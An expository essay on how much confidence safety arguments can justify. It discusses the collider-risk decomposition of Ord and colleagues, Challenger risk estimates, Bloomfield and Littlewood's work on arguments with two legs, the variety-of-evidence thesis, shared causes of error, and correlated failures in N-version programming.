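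Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk would have to be to count as acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people alive at the time. If society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths (the number killed multiplied by the probability of disaster), that probability would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They stressed that these figures were illustrative, but they found no plausible set of figures that met the limit without substantial further argument. They concluded that the safety report should not settle the question, and they wanted people from outside physics to help assess the reliability of the argument.

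### Testing a system whose tests may be wrong

Engineers run into the same problem at much less extreme probabilities. Suppose the infusion pump's engineers want to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. A pump that failed on exactly 1 in 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of getting through 4,603 tests without a failure. If the engineers initially treat every possible failure rate as equally likely, they can be 99% confident in the claim after the pump passes all 4,603 tests.

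Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, point out that the 99% depends on assumptions, such as that the tests represent real use and that the demands are statistically independent. Let $a$ be the doubt that remains if the assumptions hold, and $p$ the doubt about the assumptions. In the worst case the claim is certainly false whenever an assumption is, so:

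$$\text{doubt about the claim} \le a(1 - p) + p$$

This is the earlier decomposition with "the claim is false" in place of harm, and with the probability that the claim is false given an unsound argument set to 1. If $a$ and $p$ are both 1%, the bound is 1.99%, so a 1% doubt about the assumptions roughly doubles the remaining doubt about the pump.

The obvious remedy is to run more tests, but it soon stops helping:

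| Failure-free tests | Doubt if the assumptions hold | Bound with 1% doubt about the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 4,600 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 6,900 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 9,200 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The bound never falls below 1%, however many tests the engineers run. If salt water on a bench behaves differently from a thick drug on a ward, repeating the salt-water test won't reveal the difference. To reduce that part of the doubt, the engineers need evidence about the assumption itself or separate evidence that doesn't rely on it. Mathematical proof has the same weakness. A proof that the software meets its specification leaves no doubt of the first kind, but the specification may not describe what nurses and patients need.

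A long clean run can increase doubt about an assumption. Suppose the engineers think there's a 1% chance that the failure counter is broken and will always read zero, which would guarantee a clean run. If the counter works, they think the pump has a 50% chance of a clean run. By Bayes' rule, a clean run then raises the probability of a broken counter to about 2%.

### Do experts allow for this doubt?

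Physicists routinely publish an estimate of their own error, and better measurements later show how good the estimate was. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was off by 0.6%, or three times his stated standard deviation, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2002; first published in 1986) mentions a worse case from particle physics. Six measurements of one quantity made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations.

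Such examples could be exceptions, so Henrion and Fischhoff also counted how often physicists' errors fell outside their 98% intervals. If physicists judge their uncertainty correctly, about 2% of errors should. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% did. In seven smaller sets of measurements, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

Part of the reason is probably how laboratories estimate error. Youden (1961) noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that they often rely on repeated observations under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating a measurement shows how much the readings scatter, but every reading uses the same wrong value for the viscosity of air, much as every pump test uses the same salt water. Particle physicists now generally don't take a discovery seriously below five standard deviations. At face value, that threshold allows a false alarm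 less than once in a million times, which would be needlessly strict if the stated errors were the only ones.

Selective publication may explain some of the overconfidence in older values of physical constants, although particle physicists publish nearly everything they measure. Physicists have precise theories and rivals eager to repeat their work, so it is hard to expect other experts to do better.

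After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident. In it, he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on one flight. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and management said 1 in 100,000. By management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

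The record of earlier rockets did not support that figure. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the success rate of a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

Officials also relied on a model of seal erosion that they had little reason to trust. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-ring seals by up to a third of their radius. Since a ring in an experiment failed only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion showed that they didn't understand the seal. They predicted erosion with a curve fitted to scattered data, some of it twice the predicted value. Feynman had no great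 objection to the formula itself, but he did object to "believing the answer".

At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is about 22%. At management's figure of 1 in 100,000, it is 0.025%. The loss of *Challenger* on the twenty-fifth flight therefore favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 900 to 1.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to calculate the risk at earlier launches. It was about 1 in 12 for the first flight and barely fell over the first 25. At that rate, the shuttle had only about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did, so the estimate may be somewhat high, but it would have to be far too high for management's estimate to be right.

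### Is the second term arbitrary?

Many people accept the decomposition but object that nobody knows the probability of harm given an unsound argument. The figure of one in a thousand in the first example had no evidence behind it. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, objects more generally to arguments that assign a non-negligible probability to an implausible claim and then rely on the high stakes to justify their conclusion. It argues that such probabilities need extensive support. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), however, holds that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

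Leaving out the second term amounts to setting it to zero, which also needs support. The term can be included without forbidding every action. Ord and colleagues consider someone who fears that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two fears cancel. A collider at least has a proposed mechanism for causing a disaster.

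For many engineered systems, past failures give a starting estimate of how far an assessment may understate risk. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, note that new rockets have failed much more often than risk assessments predicted, because the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle whose early faults have been fixed. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared known with actual risk in several industries. Just before *Challenger*'s last flight, the shuttle's actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found. For nuclear reactors, a major American study in 1975 predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of operation. Reactors worldwide had three core melts in about 15,000 years, which is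 four times the predicted rate, and the early rate was ten times the prediction.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding an allowance to the known risk. The allowance is about four times the known risk for new technology built under time pressure by an organisation that doesn't put safety ahead of cost and schedule. It is zero for a system that has been used at least 125 times and whose risk has levelled off. If engineers calculated a risk of 1 in 10,000 for a new pump built under those pressures, they would work with 1 in 2,000.

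It is doubtful that this multiplier works for colliders. Five times one in a billion is one in 200 million, still far below the one in a million that the decomposition gave. A multiplier assumes that overlooked risks shrink along with the known ones. Benjamin and colleagues have reason to expect that in engineering, where fixing one hazard often guards against others. But if physicists have the wrong theory of strange matter, calculating a smaller risk from that theory doesn't make the error less dangerous.

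Another reply is to assume the worst case, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues do in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. If an expert has doubt $x$ that a system's failure probability is below $y$, and the system always fails when the expert is wrong, the chance of failure on the next use is still at most $x + y - xy$.

The protection software for the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. At one stage, some people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. If "fairly confident" meant 99%, the worst-case failure rate is about 1 in 100, ten times worse than 1 in 1,000. To guarantee 1 in 1,000 this way, they would have needed about 99.91% confidence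 in the 1 in 10,000 figure. Extensive testing after the reactor was licensed did support 1 in 1,000 with high confidence.

The worst case is much less useful for a collider. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed argument, it allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the Earth, and a rule that strict would rule out a great deal of harmless research. A test of sensitivity is more informative. Keeping the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, an assessor can try a range of values for the unknown probability:

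| Probability of harm if the argument is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 billion |

The overall risk varies enormously between rows, so no single row can serve as the answer. But if any risk below 1 in 100,000 is acceptable, the assessor only has to judge whether the probability of harm if the main argument fails is below about 1 in 100. If the limit is a few in a billion, someone has to argue that this probability is about one in a million, and that argument could be wrong too.

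Ord and colleagues applied a similar test to their own paper. If there's a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that people should take safety reports at face value, the overall risk in their example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report.

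## What a second line of evidence adds

A second line of evidence can reduce doubt that more salt-water tests would not. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a British defence standard that pairs a logical proof with statistics from testing, and an air traffic standard that backs up a complex argument with a deliberately simple one. Sometimes two teams analyse the same evidence without talking to each other. Engineers had used such combinations for years without a formal theory of how much confidence a second line should add.

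### Multiplying the doubts

Suppose a proof and a test campaign both support the claim that the pump's dose code is correct, and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. If the two are unsound independently of each other, there is only a 1% chance that both are. In the other 99% of cases at least one line is sound, so the claim is true. In general:

$$\text{doubt about the claim} = d_1 \times d_2$$

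Bloomfield and Littlewood consider two arguments that each give 90% confidence to be independent if together they give 99%. They think real arguments are unlikely to meet that standard.

The product of doubts rests on three assumptions:

- A sound line guarantees the claim. (If the claim could also be true when both lines are unsound, 99% is a minimum.)
- The lines are unsound independently of each other. Without this assumption, the chance that both are unsound could be anything from 0% to 10%, and the guaranteed confidence anything from 100% down to 90%.
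- The 10% is the chance that the line itself is unsound. It is not the doubt left after the assessor has combined the line with everything they believed before.

The third assumption is easy to miss. Suppose the committee is already 80% confident in the code, which is odds of 4 to 1, and either report alone would raise that to 90%, or 9 to 1. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If the reports are conditionally independent given the claim, together they give odds of 4 × 2.25 × 2.25, or about 20 to 1, which is 95% confidence. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 99% because it counts the committee's initial confidence twice. If the committee started at 90% and both reports were worthless, multiplying would still give 99%.

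### When both sets of assumptions can fail

Bloomfield and Littlewood worked through an example with two lines of statistical evidence. Each line would leave 10% doubt if its assumptions held, and the engineers have 10% doubt about each set of assumptions. Either line alone gives 81% confidence under the worst-case bound for a single line.

Let $r$ be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. In that case, Bloomfield and Littlewood assume the worst, which is that the claim is false too. Otherwise at least one line is valid, and they keep the doubt $a$ that a single valid line would leave:

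$$\text{doubt about the claim} \le a(1 - r) + r$$

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from both lines |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 1% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 81% |

If the two sets of assumptions each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%. That chance rises to 10% if they always fail together, in which case the second line adds nothing.

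Confidence never gets above 90% in this table because the formula treats two valid lines as no better than one, which is very cautious. If both lines are valid tests of the same pump, they amount to one longer test, and doubling a run of 2,300 failure-free tests cuts the statistical doubt from 10% to about 1%. If the assumptions are also independent, the total doubt is 3.6%, the same as 19% times 19%. So multiplying the doubts can be right for statistical evidence, but only if the assumptions fail independently and the remaining statistical doubts also multiply.

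A proof can add more, because it leaves no statistical doubt when its assumptions hold. Combining a test campaign that gives 81% confidence with a proof that gives 90% yields 98.1%, again if the assumptions are independent. Even if they are, a single test failure would refute the proof's conclusion that the software has no faults, leaving only the test evidence, which might still be enough. With one failure and 6,635 successes, engineers could be 99% confident that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

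Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions behind the two lines of evidence would be independent. If engineers discover that their tests didn't represent real use, they have learned that they understand the system less well than they thought, and they should also worry that the specification behind the proof is incomplete. Engineers can try to choose assumptions that are unlikely to fail together, but they would probably have to assume less in each line and collect more evidence to compensate.

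### A specification that misleads both lines

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of testing combined with formal verification, which checks mathematically that software meets its specification. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which uncertain quantities directly affect the probabilities of others. It works like this:

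- The specification is either correct or wrong. If it is wrong, the test oracle is more likely to be wrong too, and the software is more likely to fail often.
- The verification result depends on the software and the specification. A wrong specification lets any software pass.
- The test result depends on the software and the oracle. A wrong oracle never shows a failure.

Littlewood and Wright considered the claim that a piece of software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. They calculated how much doubt remains about this claim when the software passes verification and completes 4,602 tests without a failure.

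In one setting, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. Given a correct specification, verification passes faulty software 10% of the time and rejects perfect software 10% of the time. In another setting, the specification has a 65% chance of being correct and the oracle 50%, there is again a 10% chance that both are wrong, and verification makes fewer mistakes. The first and last rows of this table follow from their formulas and numbers:

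| Doubt about the claim | 80% / 80% setting | 65% / 50% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 21% | 20% |
| After verification only | 12% | 12% |
| After testing only | 7.4% | 12% |
| After both | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Product of the two single-line doubts | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Bayes' rule, assuming conditional independence | 4.2% | 7.3% |

The product of doubts is too low by a factor of seven in one setting and three in the other. Much of this error comes from counting the assessor's prior confidence of about 80% twice, rather than from the specification. The bottom row corrects for the double counting, so the difference between it and the "after both" row comes from dependence between the lines of evidence.

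In the 80% / 80% setting, dependence between the specification and the oracle raises the doubt from 4.2% to 6.2%, because both are wrong 10% of the time, compared with 4% if they were independent. Adding verification to testing therefore reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

In the 65% / 50% setting, the second line cuts the doubt by almost two thirds, helped by dependence between errors in the specification and the oracle. Littlewood and Wright describe the two as tending to be wrong together, slightly more strongly than before. But in the probabilities they list, both are wrong 10% of the time, less than the 17.5% that independence would give. If the dependence were positive and as strong as they describe, their formula would give about 9% doubt after both lines instead of 4.5%. Their best example of a useful second line therefore depends on errors that coincide less often than independent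 errors would. Engineers would need a good reason to expect that, since experiments with separately written programs have found even independence very hard to achieve.

### How passing a check can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright found that a second favourable result can leave an assessor less confident than the first result alone. In this respect, evidence differs from backup equipment. If a pump has two valves and either can stop a runaway flow, the pair is at least as reliable as the better valve.

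An extreme version of the 80% / 80% setting shows how. Suppose the specification and the oracle are always both right or both wrong. Littlewood and Wright consider such a perfect link unbelievable, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Imagine 1,000 systems, and call a system unsafe if it fails on more than 1 in 1,000 demands.

1. In 200 of the 1,000, the specification and the oracle are wrong. About 59 of these systems are unsafe. In the other 800, the specification and the oracle are right, and about 147 systems are unsafe.
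2. Testing passes all 200 systems with a wrong oracle. It passes about 471 of the other 800, and almost none of those are unsafe. That leaves 671 systems, of which 59 are unsafe, so the doubt is 8.8%.
3. Verification passes all 200 systems with a wrong specification. It rejects about 104 of the 471 with a correct one. Of these, 40 are perfect systems rejected by mistake, and nearly all the rest have faults too rare to make the claim false. That leaves 567 systems, of which 59 are unsafe, so the doubt is 10.4%.

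Verification alone would have reduced the doubt from 21% to 12%, because it would have caught most of the unsafe systems that had a correct specification. But testing had already caught those, and verification couldn't catch the unsafe systems that remained. Among systems that passed testing, an unsafe one has a better than 99% chance of passing verification, and a safe one has about an 83% chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.83, so by Bayes' rule, passing verification lowers the odds that a system is safe.

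Littlewood and Wright also searched by computer for cases with a larger effect. In one of them, verification alone raises confidence from 80% to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96%, but the two together give only 96.7%. Fewer than 1 in 100 systems would pass verification against a correct specification, because almost all of them have some fault, but every system would pass against a wrong one. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the specification is wrong, and it raises the doubt about the specification from 0.04% after testing alone to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs needed for this example look unrealistic.

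### Is the effect real?

The model's worst-case assumptions may explain this result. Littlewood and Wright assumed, as a precaution, that a wrong specification lets everything pass, but this also makes each pass slight evidence that the specification is wrong.

Tyrväinen (2014), in *Counterintuitive results from Bayesian belief network software reliability model*, a report for the Finnish research institute VTT, tested this explanation on simpler examples with only one line of evidence. In one example from Littlewood and Wright, 17,921 failure-free tests reduce confidence from 99.6% to 67%, because such a long run without failures suggests that the oracle is broken. The example assumes that a wrong oracle never shows a failure. Tyrväinen instead gave a wrong oracle some chance of working well enough to show failures eventually. When that chance was 50%, confidence after testing was about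 79%. When it was 90%, confidence was about 94%, still lower than before the tests. The tests raised confidence only when a wrong oracle was almost certain to reveal failures eventually.

Verification had much the same effect. Under the original assumption, a pass reduced confidence from 99.97% to 77%. If a wrong specification let faulty software through only 20% of the time, confidence fell only to 94%. Tyrväinen concluded that a clean result could in theory lower confidence, and that this doesn't depend on the model's particular formulas.

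It is rational to lower confidence in a system's safety whenever an unsafe system is more likely than a safe one to produce the observed result, and this can happen without special assumptions. The worst-case assumptions exaggerate the drop, however. The examples also require particular starting beliefs, such as near certainty that a correct specification leads to a good enough system and a wrong one to a bad system. Nobody has shown that experts assessing real systems hold such beliefs, and Littlewood and Wright say their results are neutral on whether they do.

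In Littlewood and Wright's model, a clean test run can't lower confidence that the software never fails, because perfect software is certain to pass. For the weaker claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands, they found no case where clean tests reduced confidence after a favourable verification had raised it. In one case, though, the tests raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

### Varied evidence against repeated evidence

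In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, evidence from different sources supports a claim more strongly than similar evidence from the same source. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, describes exceptions to the thesis.

In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or completely random. Suppose a device for checking doses has a 20% chance of working. A working device is always right, and a broken one passes 20% of pumps at random. The committee starts with 50% confidence that a pump is accurate, and a pass raises this to 69%. If the same device passes the pump again, confidence rises to 88%. If a second device of the same kind passes it instead, confidence rises only to 84%.

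Repeating the test does better here because a random device would probably have failed the pump at least once. Two passes in a row are evidence that the device works, and if it works, the pump is accurate. With $r$ for the probability that a device works and $a$ for the probability that a broken one gives a pass, repeating is better whenever:

$$(1 - a)(1 - r) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the example, the left side is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

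Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that unreliable scientific instruments rarely behave like this. When physicists on the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light, other scientists suspected a fixed error in the set-up. Running the same experiment again would have reproduced the error. A second team, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but had its own detector, so its measurements could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector.

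Claveau therefore assumed that an unreliable source is biased and always gives the same answer. In the dose example, 20% of broken devices would pass every pump and the rest would pass none. A second pass from the same device adds nothing, and confidence stays at 69%. A pass from another device still raises it to 84%. In this model, two fully independent sources always give stronger support than one source used twice. The model fits most safety testing better than Bovens and Hartmann's, because a bench test with the wrong fluid is wrong in the same way every time.

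Claveau found another exception to the thesis when sources were allowed to be partly independent. A small increase in independence could sometimes weaken the support for a claim, but only if each source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. This exception is less secure than the earlier one because Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found two kinds of inconsistency in how Claveau measured partial independence. Landes (2018), in *Variety of Evidence*, had also measured variety by entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty, and reported that the thesis held in many of the resulting models but not all.

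A more realistic model allows good instruments to make random errors and biased ones to give an unwelcome answer occasionally. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, found that the thesis can fail in this model too, but over a considerably smaller range than in the earlier models. Repeating a study with the same instrument is better than using a different one only if the ratio of false positives to true positives is lower for the biased instrument than for the unbiased one.

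Suppose an unbiased medical study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time, so a positive result is 16 times as likely when the effect is real. If a biased study always detects a real effect, repeating it would be better than adding the unbiased study only if it reported a nonexistent effect less than 6.25% of the time. A study that good is hardly biased, and a positive result from it is stronger evidence than one from the unbiased study. This exception therefore gives an assessor little reason to prefer repetition when the worry is that a source is badly biased.

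A more troubling exception arises when one source checks different consequences of a claim. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives an example in which this exception occurs even though the source is probably reliable. In a pump version of the example, a casing leak leaves moisture on the circuit board in 33% of cases and corrosion on the battery contacts in 33%, while each sign appears in only 1% of pumps without a leak. An inspector has a 75% chance of being reliable. An unreliable inspector either always reports the sign (33% chance) or never does (67% chance).

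The committee starts with 50% confidence that there is a leak. A report of moisture raises this to 79%, and a second moisture check by the same inspector leaves it unchanged. If the inspector instead checks the battery and reports corrosion, confidence falls to 67%. Even a leaking pump would show both signs only about 11% of the time, but an inspector who always reports trouble would report both every time. The probability that the inspector has this bias rises from 8% to 39% after the moisture report and to 67% after the corrosion report.

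Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. In over a quarter of the combinations of values they examined, testing slightly more varied consequences failed to strengthen the claim. That share is not the probability of meeting such a case in practice. It also comes from an extension of the measure that Landes criticised, but the inspector example doesn't use that measure.

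## Shared causes of error

A biased inspector can distort every report they write, and a badly calibrated instrument can distort every test that relies on it. People who read the results may not know that the tests used the same instrument.

*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a project in which engineers learned, after issuing the safety case, that one piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This put every test involving that equipment in doubt, and those tests supported many parts of the argument. The diagram didn't show that the tests shared equipment, because engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, and a tree has no line joining two pieces of evidence on different branches.

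Hobbs and colleagues propose labelling each piece of evidence with the people who produced and approved it, the equipment used and the dates. A program can then lower the confidence in everything that shares a label and recalculate confidence in the top-level claim. They tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. The program flagged a reviewer who had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after its author submitted it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. When the program lowered confidence in her approvals, confidence in the top-level claim fell by about 68%. That figure depends on confidence levels that Hobbs and colleagues treat as starting points, not accurate values, but it is a good reason to check her work first.

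Labels reveal a shared cause only if someone thought to record it. Hobbs and colleagues admit that the list of things to record could go on forever, to the supplier of each instrument and then to that supplier's suppliers. Some shared causes are in no record. The infusion pump's engineers and alarm technicians may both have assumed that salt water flows like a drug. In Littlewood and Wright's model, a wrong specification undermines both the proof and the tests. Two programmers who have never met may have learned the same wrong rule at school, and two AI models may have learned it from the same web pages.

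### Five tests with one blind spot

Suppose a committee thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe, and runs five tests on it. A safe system always passes, and each test misses an unsafe system 30% of the time. The system passes all five.

If the tests miss unsafe systems independently, an unsafe system passes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Among 100,000 systems like this one, all 80,000 safe ones pass, and so do about 49 of the 20,000 unsafe ones. The chance that a system with five passes is unsafe is then 49 in 80,049, or about 0.06%.

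Suppose that 10% of unsafe systems have a fault that none of the five tests can detect, perhaps because all five use the same simulator. Each test still misses 30% of unsafe systems overall, so it misses about 22% of those without the hidden fault. Of the 20,000 unsafe systems, the 2,000 with the hidden fault pass all five tests, as do about 10 of the other 18,000. The chance that a system with five passes is unsafe is now 2,010 in 82,010, or about 2.5%, which is 40 times as high as before.

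In general, let $u$ be the initial probability that the system is unsafe, $b$ the probability that an unsafe system falls in the shared blind spot, and $m$ the miss rate outside it. After $n$ passes:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{u\,[\,b + (1-b)\,m^n\,]}{u\,[\,b + (1-b)\,m^n\,] + (1-u)}$$

| Tests passed | Doubt if misses are independent | Doubt with a 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
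| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.67% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 2.4% |

The first row is the same in both columns, so validating each test separately can't reveal the problem. An assessor could know every test's miss rate exactly and still be wrong by a factor of 40 about what five passes mean. To find the blind spot, the assessor has to check whether the tests miss the same unsafe systems.

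Five more tests on the same simulator would barely reduce the 2.5% doubt. A single test that doesn't use the simulator, and that misses 30% of unsafe systems whether or not they have the hidden fault, would cut it to about 0.75%. For the original five tests to reduce the doubt to 0.1%, the blind spot could cover no more than about 1 in 600 unsafe systems. The five passes can't show that the blind spot is that small, so the committee would need other evidence, such as a record of past faults that got through all five tests.

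### The effective number of sources

Many findings are estimates rather than pass-or-fail results. Suppose ten hospitals measure how far the pump's average dose is from the set dose, and each estimate has a standard error of 1% of the dose. All ten use the same model of flow meter, which accounts for 30% of the variance in each hospital's error. The correlation between any two hospitals' errors is then 0.3, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always move together.

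Averaging the ten estimates makes the hospitals' separate errors largely cancel, but the flow meter's error stays. If each of $n$ estimates has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the variance of the average is:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[\,1 + (n-1)\,r\,]$$

An average of $k$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that would be just as precise:

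$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965). For the ten hospitals, it gives 10/3.7, or about 2.7. A committee that treated the hospitals as independent would report a standard error of 0.32%, when the true figure is 0.61%.

| Number of sources | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
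| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.3, even a very large number of hospitals provides no more information than about 3.3 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out such limits for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". The same limit of $1/r$ appears in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), which combines probability judgments from equally correlated experts.

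The formula is about averages, and it can overstate how many independent tests a set is worth when the question is whether every test will miss the same fault. This is because the correlation between pairs of tests doesn't determine how often all of them miss together. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between two tests' misses is about 0.26, so the formula counts the five tests as 2.5 independent ones. But an unsafe system passes all five about 10% of the time, which is how often it would pass 1.9 independent tests. With more tests, the formula's result would rise towards 3.9, while the true figure would stay at 1.9.

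### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two of three will rarely be wrong at once. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, but instead of using a majority vote, it compared their outputs and disconnected the system if they disagreed.

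Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this idea with 27 students at two universities on opposite sides of the United States. Each student wrote a program that took simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification, which earlier researchers' experience had helped to clean up, and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

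Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of those cases.

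About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame for any of the common faults. Copying between classmates doesn't explain them either, because in a preliminary analysis every common fault turned up at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

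Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a reason to expect this. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. Choose two programmers at random, with no contact between them. On any particular input, the chance that both programs fail is $\theta(x)^2$. Over all the inputs that the software meets in use, the chance is the average of that square:

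$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The second term is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. So programmers who share no textbook, teacher or employer will still tend to fail together if some parts of the problem are harder than others.

Suppose 99% of inputs never cause trouble, and 10% of programs fail on each of the other 1%. The average program fails on 1 input in 1,000. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on 1 input in a million. Instead, they both fail on 1 in 10,000, because any input that makes one program fail must be among the troublesome 1%, where the other program also has a 10% chance of failing.

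Eckhardt and Lee also considered majority votes. In one of their examples, the average program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs, and the designers want the system to fail on fewer than 1 in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but with the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it would take seventeen. That figure is an illustration, because nobody had yet measured how difficulty varies in real software. Adding versions also makes the majority more likely to be wrong on any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong.

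### The dispute over the experiment

Several supporters of N-version programming attacked the 1986 result, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

One objection was that a later UCLA experiment with six programs had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 faults that its researchers removed before accepting the programs. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted faults in the code, whereas voting depends on how often programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, many simultaneous failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence.

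Critics also said that the programming process was casual and the testing too light. But the average program failed on only 0.07% of cases, a far lower rate than in the only earlier UCLA study that reported a comparable figure. Better testing might not have helped, either. Knight and Leveson cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They thought this made sense because people who write tests are liable to overlook the same things as people who write programs.

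The critics pointed out that the task was small, with a 6-page specification compared to 64 pages at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer document told programmers which algorithms to use and so left less room for the programs to differ. Both experiments used students, and neither program was large by industrial standards.

The best evidence in the dispute came from a NASA study of 20 programs run on 921,000 cases. It also found that the programs' failures were not independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the research team. This seems to settle the narrow question Knight and Leveson asked, but not how strong the dependence is in professional software, where a more careful development process might well reduce it.

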